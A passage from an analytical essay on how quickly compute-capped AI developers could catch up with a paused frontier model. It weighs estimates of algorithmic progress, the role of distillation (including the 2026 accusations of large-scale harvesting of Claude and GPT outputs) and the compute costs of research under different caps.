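Suppose GPT-4 had been the paused frontier and all other developers had been capped at 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The gap would have been 21-fold. Under the basic formula, algorithmic progress of 8.6× a year would close it in 17 months. DeepSeek-V2, trained with almost exactly 10^24 FLOP, passed the June version of GPT-4 on the ECI 14 months after GPT-4's release, and Phi-4 passed the March version after 21 months. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training adds about seven months to both observed times.

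But the leaders didn't pause. By the time Phi-4 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1-preview scored ten points above GPT-4 on the ECI. Followers could learn from these models, whereas under a pause the best model they could have learned from would have been GPT-4. They also learned from their own training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which a cap would have forbidden. Both advantages probably helped them match GPT-4 sooner than they would have under a pause.

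The match may also have come later than it would have under a cap, because hardly anyone was trying to match GPT-4 with as little compute as possible. Most developers wanted to beat the newest models with whatever compute they had. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used more than three times the hypothetical cap and scored seven points above GPT-4. Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would have put all their effort into runs of that size and might have matched GPT-4 earlier.

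Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't adjust the 14 to 21 months to estimate how long catching up would take during a pause. The figures show that followers can close a 21-fold gap in benchmark scores in under two years when frontier models keep improving and producing data that followers can train on.

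## How far the estimates of the yearly rate can be trusted

The GPT-4 comparisons gave rates from 3× to 14× a year, depending on what counted as a match. Estimates of a general rate across many models vary at least as widely.

### The estimates side by side

For the old figure of 3× a year, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted text from standard collections, and fitted this formula:

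loss = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the time in years, and A, B, α and β are constants. The growth rates p and q are how much more developers get out of each parameter and each token every year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at a rate of p + q.

In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.8× to 6.4×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a matching range of 2–6×, based on a 2024 study.

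That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the preferred version is correct. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions. When they pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit, the interval widened to between 1.6× and 256× a year. They also warned that their data contain no direct example of the huge savings the trend implies over many years. They don't consider their work compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones, which is roughly what a follower under a strict cap would attempt.

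Later estimates use broader measures than text prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* placed 179 models on one capability scale and estimated the rate in three ways. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed all of this work in the Epoch AI essay on software progress and gave his own best guess.

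| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Loss fitted to model size, training text and date | 3× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%); 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 12 Llama models for the effect of compute; frontier models up to 2025 for the trend | Effect of compute estimated within model families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
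| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | Models with compute estimates, up to 2025 | Capability fitted to compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | Models with compute estimates, up to 2025 | Fall in compute within narrow bands of capability | 10× | 2× to 400× (all results) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families; time horizons, 2019–2025 | Time horizon fitted to compute within families | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
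| Best guess in the Epoch AI essay | The studies above and others | Judgement, counting post-training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The central values would close the 500-fold gap in 2.1 to 5.7 years. Ho's 80% interval alone allows anything from 1.6 to nine years.

Ho doubts that different methods would all indicate fast progress by coincidence. But the estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. He helped lead both papers behind the first four rows, and two of the estimates rely on the Llama 3.1 models.

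Work from late 2026 hasn't settled the yearly rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or more human researchers. It takes the rate of efficiency progress from existing studies, which disagree by an order of magnitude. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

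### How twelve Llama models set the rate

The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a model gains when its training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The rest of its capability, b, stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. If two models used the same compute, the more capable one has the higher b.

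One model isn't enough to separate k from b. The researchers therefore looked for families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Within such a family, b should be the same for every model, so the slope of the line is k. The researchers had enough data for three families (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

With that value they could calculate b for any model with a known score and a compute estimate. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts this gain into compute:

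yearly factor = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

An error in k affects this calculation twice. If k is too low, the calculation attributes too little of the frontier's progress to growth in compute and too much to better software. Converting that software gain back into compute then exaggerates it further, because a lower k means that more compute is needed to produce the same improvement.

The paper's results imply that these models gained about 0.61 units of capability a year while their training compute grew nearly sixfold a year, which adds 1.75 to its natural logarithm. At Llama 2's slope of 0.20 units of capability per unit of log compute, the extra compute accounts for 0.35 units of the gain. That leaves 0.26 for software, a rate of e^(0.26/0.20), or about 4× a year. At Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.21 units and leaves 0.40. These rounded inputs give 28× a year, while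 the paper reports about 20×. Using the paper's figure, a slope 40% lower makes the rate about five times as high and cuts the wait to close a 500-fold gap from 4.5 years to about two.

The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 has the lower slope. They were suspicious of it but had no strong reason to exclude it. Keeping distilled models in the data, which added the Qwen2.5 family, gave a rate of about 5×. They also tried fitting k to every model with a compute estimate, which gave a slope of 0.22 and a rate of 2.7× to 3.5×. That approach uses far more data but tends to overstate k, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and a single line attributes the gains from both to compute.

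Using families avoids that bias but may introduce another. Whitfill and colleagues note that Meta trained all the Llama 3 models on the same text, so the larger ones have more parameters but no more data. Frontier developers have probably increased both together, so the slope within a Llama family may differ from the frontier's slope. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, a single slope fitted their 30 data points better, explaining 95% of the variation within families instead of 91%. They still don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families.

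All of these fits also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues estimate from their model that the Transformer gives a 7.2-fold saving, while Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments allowed the saving to vary with scale, extrapolate to an 846-fold saving.

### When some developers have better methods

In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. Such differences matter more if they are related to the size of training runs, and they can be, because developers can see in small experiments how good their methods are before deciding how much data and compute to use.

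This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with excellent methods use only modest datasets because those are enough to beat their rivals. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The size of these errors depends on his assumptions about how much developers differ.

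He has one piece of evidence that the error is large. In the formula above, β measures how much the loss falls as the amount of training text increases. It is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The yearly improvement in the use of data, q, is calculated by dividing the fall in loss over time by β, so q is nine times too large if β is nine times too small.

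The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not to the yearly multiple. Progress of 3× a year is a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.1. A ninth of that is 0.12, which means compute requirements fall by a factor of only 1.13 a year. At that rate, closing the 500-fold gap would take about fifty years.

Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper. Whitfill more cautiously describes the factor as a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 1.13× is also very hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-V2, which matched one version of GPT-4 on a broad index 14 months later with about a twentieth of the compute. The objection is a good reason not to treat 3× as a safe minimum, but it is not good evidence that the true rate of catch-up is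 close to 1.13×.

Estimating k within families solves part of the problem, since all the models in a family share the same methods. The trend in b can still be misleading, because different developers hold the frontier at different times and their methods seem to differ a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers of non-reasoning models can differ up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability. Improvements shared by all developers reduced that compute only 7.5-fold over the whole period the paper covers.

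A 61-fold difference equals 1.8 years of progress at 10× a year, or 3.7 years at 3×. If the most efficient developer made the paused frontier model and the follower was among the least efficient, the follower would need that much extra time unless it could learn the leader's methods. According to the paper, such methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. An average rate for the whole field is therefore a poor guide to when a particular follower would catch up.

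### Compute missing from the records

None of the studies in the table properly measures progress in post-training. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for it, so Ho couldn't find enough data to establish a trend. Epoch AI lists 3× a year from Anthropic, but Anthropic calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. A rough estimate for early reasoning models is a tenfold gain on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

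Leaving out post-training compute makes newer models seem to have needed less compute than they did. Suppose a developer trained an older model with 10^25 FLOP, and a newer model of equal ability used 10^24 for pre-training and another 10^24 for reinforcement learning. If the records include only pre-training, the reduction in compute looks tenfold when it is fivefold. Scher thought this hardly affected his results, because he believed most models in his data had used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. He named Grok 4 as an exception. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, estimates that ignore it will become less reliable.

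For the leading closed models, even the pre-training compute is usually a guess by outsiders. That is one reason k is based on Meta's models, whose parameter and training token counts Meta published.

Errors in compute estimates distort the yearly rate most when the models being compared were released close together. If the estimate for one of two models is wrong by a factor of two, a rate measured over one year is also wrong by a factor of two, but a rate measured over four years is wrong by only about 20%. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and, on outside estimates, around a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell that much every month, they would fall by 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. That rate is implausible, but an automatic calculation could include it.

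### Scores that rise faster than ability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a test of Shah's worry that developers tune their models to particular benchmarks. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities twice, once from nine recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score, and once from ten on which none had.

Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, equivalent to two or three months of frontier progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks produced one that large about a fifth of the time.

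But 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute when k is 0.168. If tuning raised a newer model's score by that much but didn't raise the older model's, the compute saving would look twice as large as it was. The test is also crude, because a developer can publish a score without having trained for the benchmark, or train for it without publishing a score. Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that tuning does raise followers' scores, even if this test didn't clearly detect the effect.

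Ho thinks benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper on image recognition, shows that the estimated rate can also vary about tenfold with the benchmark and the threshold. An early model could have reached an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. With a hard threshold, the early model might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. This may partly explain why Scher's results varied so much from one score to the next.

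### Comparisons at the same training compute

A simple check compares models that used about the same compute years apart, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI estimated how much more compute would have produced the same improvement in MMLU score, based on how scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. This gave a rate of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds over about five years to a total compute saving of roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

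The check supports the lower central values in the table better than the higher ones. It spans a long enough period that a moderate error in either model's compute hardly affects the result. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and most of the period came before reasoning models, so progress on newer kinds of tasks may have been faster.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains a broader version of the same check, which groups models by training compute and measures how fast the best capability in each group rose. This is the paper's closest match to a capped developer's situation. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. For models trained with close to 10^24 FLOP, the figure was 0.3, though that trend is based on only four models. The paper's main method also implies about 0.3 units a year from better software alone.

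The frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55 units a year. A follower gaining 0.3 units a year at constant compute would therefore take about 1.8 years to make up a one-year lag behind a paused frontier, and just over seven months to make up a four-month lag. This calculation doesn't use k, so the uncertainty about the Llama models doesn't affect it.

The uncertainty returns if the cap also forces the follower to train with less compute than before. A tenfold cut lowers its capability by k × ln(10) units, which is 0.28 with the slope from Llama 3.1 and 0.46 with the slope from Llama 2. At the corresponding rates of software progress, the follower needs eight months and 21 months, respectively, to make up the loss. The estimates are therefore more useful for a cap near the followers' present training compute than for one far below it.

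### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each made a checkable forecast of the least training compute that any model scoring at least 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would have used by 29 September 2026. Scher's forecast was in his analysis, and Shah gave his during their exchange. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year before that date, had scored 65.9 after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

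| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | Fall in one year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20× | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 13× | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

Shah accepted Scher's data without checking them. The forecasts were too close together for the result to give much evidence about which was right. It could have given more evidence about the old estimate, because a fall of only 3× would have left the minimum at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's.

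The date has passed, but the outcome can't be determined. Scher had expected Artificial Analysis to change the tests in its index, and a score of 65 on a later version isn't equivalent to a 65 in 2025. A fair check would need scores for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the newer small models on the same version. It would also need compute estimates for the small models, and these estimates are often missing.

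The closest comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.9, within two points of the 146.5 that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored two months earlier. If Alibaba trained it on 50 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek used. That would fall within both forecasters' intervals with seven months left, though above both central forecasts. But the number of tokens is a guess, the FLOP total leaves out reinforcement learning, and a near-tie on one index doesn't guarantee a tie on the other.

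A model trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, could have had only about 1.4 billion active parameters to meet Shah's central forecast and about 0.9 billion to meet Scher's. A developer could use a larger model and less text, but most train small models on a lot of text to make them cheap to run. The minimum could therefore have stayed above both central forecasts simply because, as with GPT-4, hardly anyone was trying to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with as little training compute as possible.

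## Learning from a frontier model that no longer improves

During a pause, followers would have no better model to learn from than the paused one. How much this slows them depends on how much of their progress came from the leaders' models.

### Answers, probabilities and practice tasks

Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce a larger one's output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the full set carries much more information than the one token the model picks. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train, according to Epoch AI. Owners of closed models rarely provide these probabilities in full, so followers mostly have to use this method with open-weight models or their own models.

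People now use "distillation" more loosely to mean training on text a stronger model wrote. Anyone who can buy answers from a model can do this.

A developer can also have the stronger model write practice tasks, grade another model's attempts, or rewrite training text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls synthetic data (text that models write for training) arguably the most useful everyday method for improving models. A model that practises on tasks with checkable results can, in principle, become better than the model that wrote them, whereas one that only copies answers can't learn much beyond the stronger model's knowledge.

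### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best public evidence on learning from a teacher model's text comes from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 800,000 examples with their reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them. The smaller models were trained only on text, so a paying customer with no access to R1's inner workings could have achieved the same gains. The essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* incorrectly describes the smaller models as having had R1's output probabilities.

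Epoch AI estimates that the examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for three passes takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the student.

The table shows the four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The last row shows a model that Guo and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. The compute figures for the Qwen models come from the rule of thumb and assume that each was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text.

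| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32-billion student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14-billion student | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7-billion student | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5-billion student | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
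| 32-billion model without a teacher | 3.5 × 10^24 | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The MATH column makes the small students look better than they are. Most of the scores are close to the test's ceiling, and the two smallest students started from Alibaba's mathematics-specialised versions of Qwen2.5. AIME scores still fell from 72.6% to 28.9% for the smallest student. GPQA questions have four options, so that student's 33.8% isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. It beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests but did much worse than either on GPQA.

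Comparing the students with the model trained without a teacher gives an estimate of how much compute the teacher saved. The 14-billion-parameter student beat that model on all four tests with less than half the pre-training compute. The 7-billion-parameter student beat it on both mathematics tests and lost by a few points on the other two, with less than a quarter of the compute. The saving was therefore between twofold and fivefold. That could be too high, because of the specialised starting point, or too low, because the students had no reinforcement learning of their own, which Guo and colleagues expect would have improved them substantially.

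The compute saving looks smaller when the goal is to match R1. The 32-billion-parameter student took slightly more pre-training compute than R1 and still scored lower on every test. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed only the two smallest students, and the better of them reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA and 57% on LiveCodeBench.

### Savings across many abilities

In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho looked for savings that hold across many kinds of task. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and therefore with about a sixth of the compute. Ho treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation saved, because Olmo 3's developers also used other improvements.

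His other evidence is the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, he thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on knowledge recall, however, and he would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

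This is the basis for his weakly held view that distillation narrows a compute gap severalfold but not tenfold. The comparison between the R1 students and the model without a teacher also supports this view. Distillation can save much more compute on a single subject such as mathematics, so a follower that distils heavily could match the paused frontier in that subject long before it does in others.

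### The dispute over Claude and GPT

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the companies mainly sought examples of reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

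More accusations followed in the autumn. On 8 September, American agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported OpenAI's allegation against Moonshot at the end of that month. Anthropic then named seven developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

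Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and widely used, but objects to competitors doing it covertly.

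These figures count exchanges and don't measure how much the followers gained. Epoch AI's essay cites a suggestion by Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo, that each exchange might contain around 10,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax would have received at least 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what R1's students received. DeepSeek would have received about 1.5 billion, less than those students but possibly still enough to matter.

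Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it has an interest in making that claim because it supports export controls on chips and cites distillation as a reason for them. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

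### Whether reinforcement learning makes teachers less useful

Lambert has also tried to judge from experience how much distillation helps. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he attributed a large part of open developers' progress to constant distillation from the best closed models. He expected this to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. By July, in *Open models recap*, he put the gain at "a few months" in a specific domain.

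He thinks that a million examples of Claude or GPT at work could once have taken a follower much of the way to the frontier. Now they mostly help a model get started in a new domain, and most of its later improvement comes from a long period of reinforcement learning. The R1 experiment is only partial evidence against this. Copying a teacher worked better than reinforcement learning alone, but the teacher was a larger model that had gained its own skill through reinforcement learning.

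Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a frontier model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them with a frontier model would be extremely expensive and slow, and might work no better than using a grader built for the task. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. Alibaba's alleged total would cover such a run, but Infobae describes that campaign as a source of fine-tuning examples.

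It isn't clear that stronger models make better teachers. According to Lambert, the leading open dataset of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and many researchers have failed to make a better one with newer models. Nobody knows why. If the same holds for the private methods of large developers, freezing the teacher would slow followers less than one might expect.

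Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand also point out that strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are available to everyone. If distillation were enough, any developer could catch up with those models by training on their outputs, but that hasn't happened. This is good evidence that distillation doesn't replace a developer's own training, but it doesn't show how much slower followers would be without it. Brand doubts that anyone will publish a proper comparison of a recent Claude model and an older open model as teachers, because publishing it would reveal how they obtained Claude's data.

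### When the teacher stands still

A pause would give followers more time to collect a frontier model's answers, but they don't seem to need it. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges a day. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, that day would have produced about seven times as much text as the models distilled from R1 received. A developer can also reuse old answers indefinitely. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

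Extra time is more useful for building better students. The R1 students all learned from the same examples, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a student built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. During a pause, followers could keep improving their own pre-training so that their students learn more from the same answers.

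If the frontier model stopped improving, compute-capped developers would lose the supply of new skills to copy. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lambert describes a similar pattern, in which OpenAI or Anthropic becomes very good in some niche and Chinese developers take examples from it to get started there. After a while, a paused model would have few such niches left to copy.

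This limit matters little while followers are far behind, because the paused model already has every ability they are trying to match, but it matters more as they catch up. None of the models distilled from R1 matched it on any test in the table, and a follower that wants to go further has to rely more on its own reinforcement learning and better base models.

The owner could also withhold the paused model. Brand expects the most capable models to become less accessible anyway, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos as an example. Restrictions short of withholding a model may only send followers to another developer's model. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new safeguards cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. According to anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK, DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Moonshot used its outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi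 K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's index score in 64 days. Nobody has confirmed the sources' claim, but if it is true, one of the fastest recent catch-ups relied on a model that OpenAI could have withheld.

If distilling from a frontier model that no longer improves cuts the compute a follower needs fivefold, the follower gets that saving only once. Distillation may still have raised the measured yearly rates of algorithmic progress, because it was spreading during the years they cover. If it spread over two years, it would have multiplied the rate by about 2.2 (the square root of five) in each of them. A measured rate of 10× a year would then include only about 4.5× from everything else.

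Followers advance at the lower rate whether they have a frozen teacher or none. With a frozen teacher, they keep the fivefold saving, which shrinks the gap in the worked example from 500-fold to 100-fold.

| Measured yearly rate | Rate without distillation | Measured rate continues | Frozen teacher | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.5× | 2.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 20× | 8.9× | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

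On these assumptions, freezing the teacher adds at most about five months to the wait, and removing it adds another nine to thirteen. The last column probably overstates the effect of withholding a model, because followers would keep the answers they had already collected and could still learn from open-weight models. The fivefold saving and the two-year spread are both guesses, and the delay from freezing the teacher depends heavily on the spread. At a measured rate of 10×, the wait with a frozen teacher would be 2.6 years with a three-year spread and 6.6 years with a one-year spread. The 2.6-year wait is slightly shorter than if the measured rate continued. Losing the teacher always adds to the wait, because followers also lose the fivefold saving. If that saving spread over two years or more, cutting off access to a paused model would slow followers more than freezing it does.

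### Counting the teacher's compute

A cap on each training run counts the student's compute but not the teacher's. DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's compute to train, but it needed BERT as its teacher, so the two together took 103%. R1's 7-billion-parameter student took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train, below a cap of 10^24. Adding R1's own 4 × 10^24 FLOP brings the total to about 4.8 × 10^24, more than six times the student's compute.

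The student's compute is the right figure for predicting when a follower will catch up, provided that the follower can use the teacher. It greatly understates the total compute used to produce the result and the compute a follower would have needed if nobody had built the teacher.

The compute used to generate training examples can also go uncounted. For the models distilled from R1, this amount was small. Guo and colleagues report that creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 H800 GPU-hours, or around $10,000 at their assumed rental price. The amount can be much larger when models generate a large share of the pre-training text, as they did for Qwen3. Generating a trillion tokens with a dense 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of a 10^24 cap. A rule that covers only training would treat all of that compute as ordinary use.

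A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but for closed models it would usually have to guess the teacher's compute. It would also have to decide how to divide that compute among all the students of the same teacher. Counting the teacher's full compute toward each student's total would stop anyone under a 10^24 cap from training on R1's outputs, and text from models like R1 is now hard to keep out of web data.

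Joint training blurs the boundary further. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, so a rule that counted only the smaller model's training compute would miss most of the compute behind it. If a cap ignores teachers altogether, a developer could finish one very large model before the cap takes effect, then use permitted training runs to pass much of its ability on to a series of smaller models.

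## Finding better algorithms without more compute for experiments

Once followers have learned what they can from the paused model, they have to close the rest of the gap through research, which also uses compute. Past rates of algorithmic progress come from years when the compute supply grew quickly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7× a year since late 2022. If algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, it will slow when that growth stops.

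Whether the growth stops depends on what a rule limits. A cap on single training runs lets developers run as many experiments as they can pay for, if each stays under the cap. A limit on total compute also covers experiments, so each one leaves less compute for the final run. Some proposed treaties would also ban certain algorithm research.

### How developers divide their compute

Most research compute goes to work other than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the research compute budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu AI from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of each company's released models, allowing for a quarter's delay between spending and release.

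| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million (July 2024 – June 2025) | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 – September 2025) | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A follower that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, but Zhipu AI's doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The shares also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

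On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs between about $1 million and $6 million. MiniMax's budget would have bought roughly fifty such runs in a year. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A capped developer only needs methods that work at scales up to the cap, and a company with MiniMax's budget could test them at the cap many times over, which the leaders can't do with their own largest runs.

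A limit on total compute would be much tighter. If a developer had 10^24 FLOP for everything it did in a year and divided it in the proportions in the table, its final run would get only about 1 to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller run would add 1.3 to 2.1 years to the wait with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, or 0.6 to 1 year at 10×, even if research did not slow down.

### What past discoveries cost

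*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their three predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and noted how powerful the hardware was. The experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute.

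Among the others, the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the growth.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute limits. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

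Thirteen of the 36 innovations listed in Barnett's appendix do equivalent mathematics faster, with less memory or across more chips. Like the chip-specific speedups that Byrnes counted separately, they don't make a model better under a cap counted in FLOP. The table gives a recount of Barnett's list, first for all the innovations, then without those thirteen, and finally for 2024 alone.

| Limit on the experiments behind one innovation | All 36 | The 23 that change the mathematics | The 8 from 2024 |
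|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 23 | 8 |

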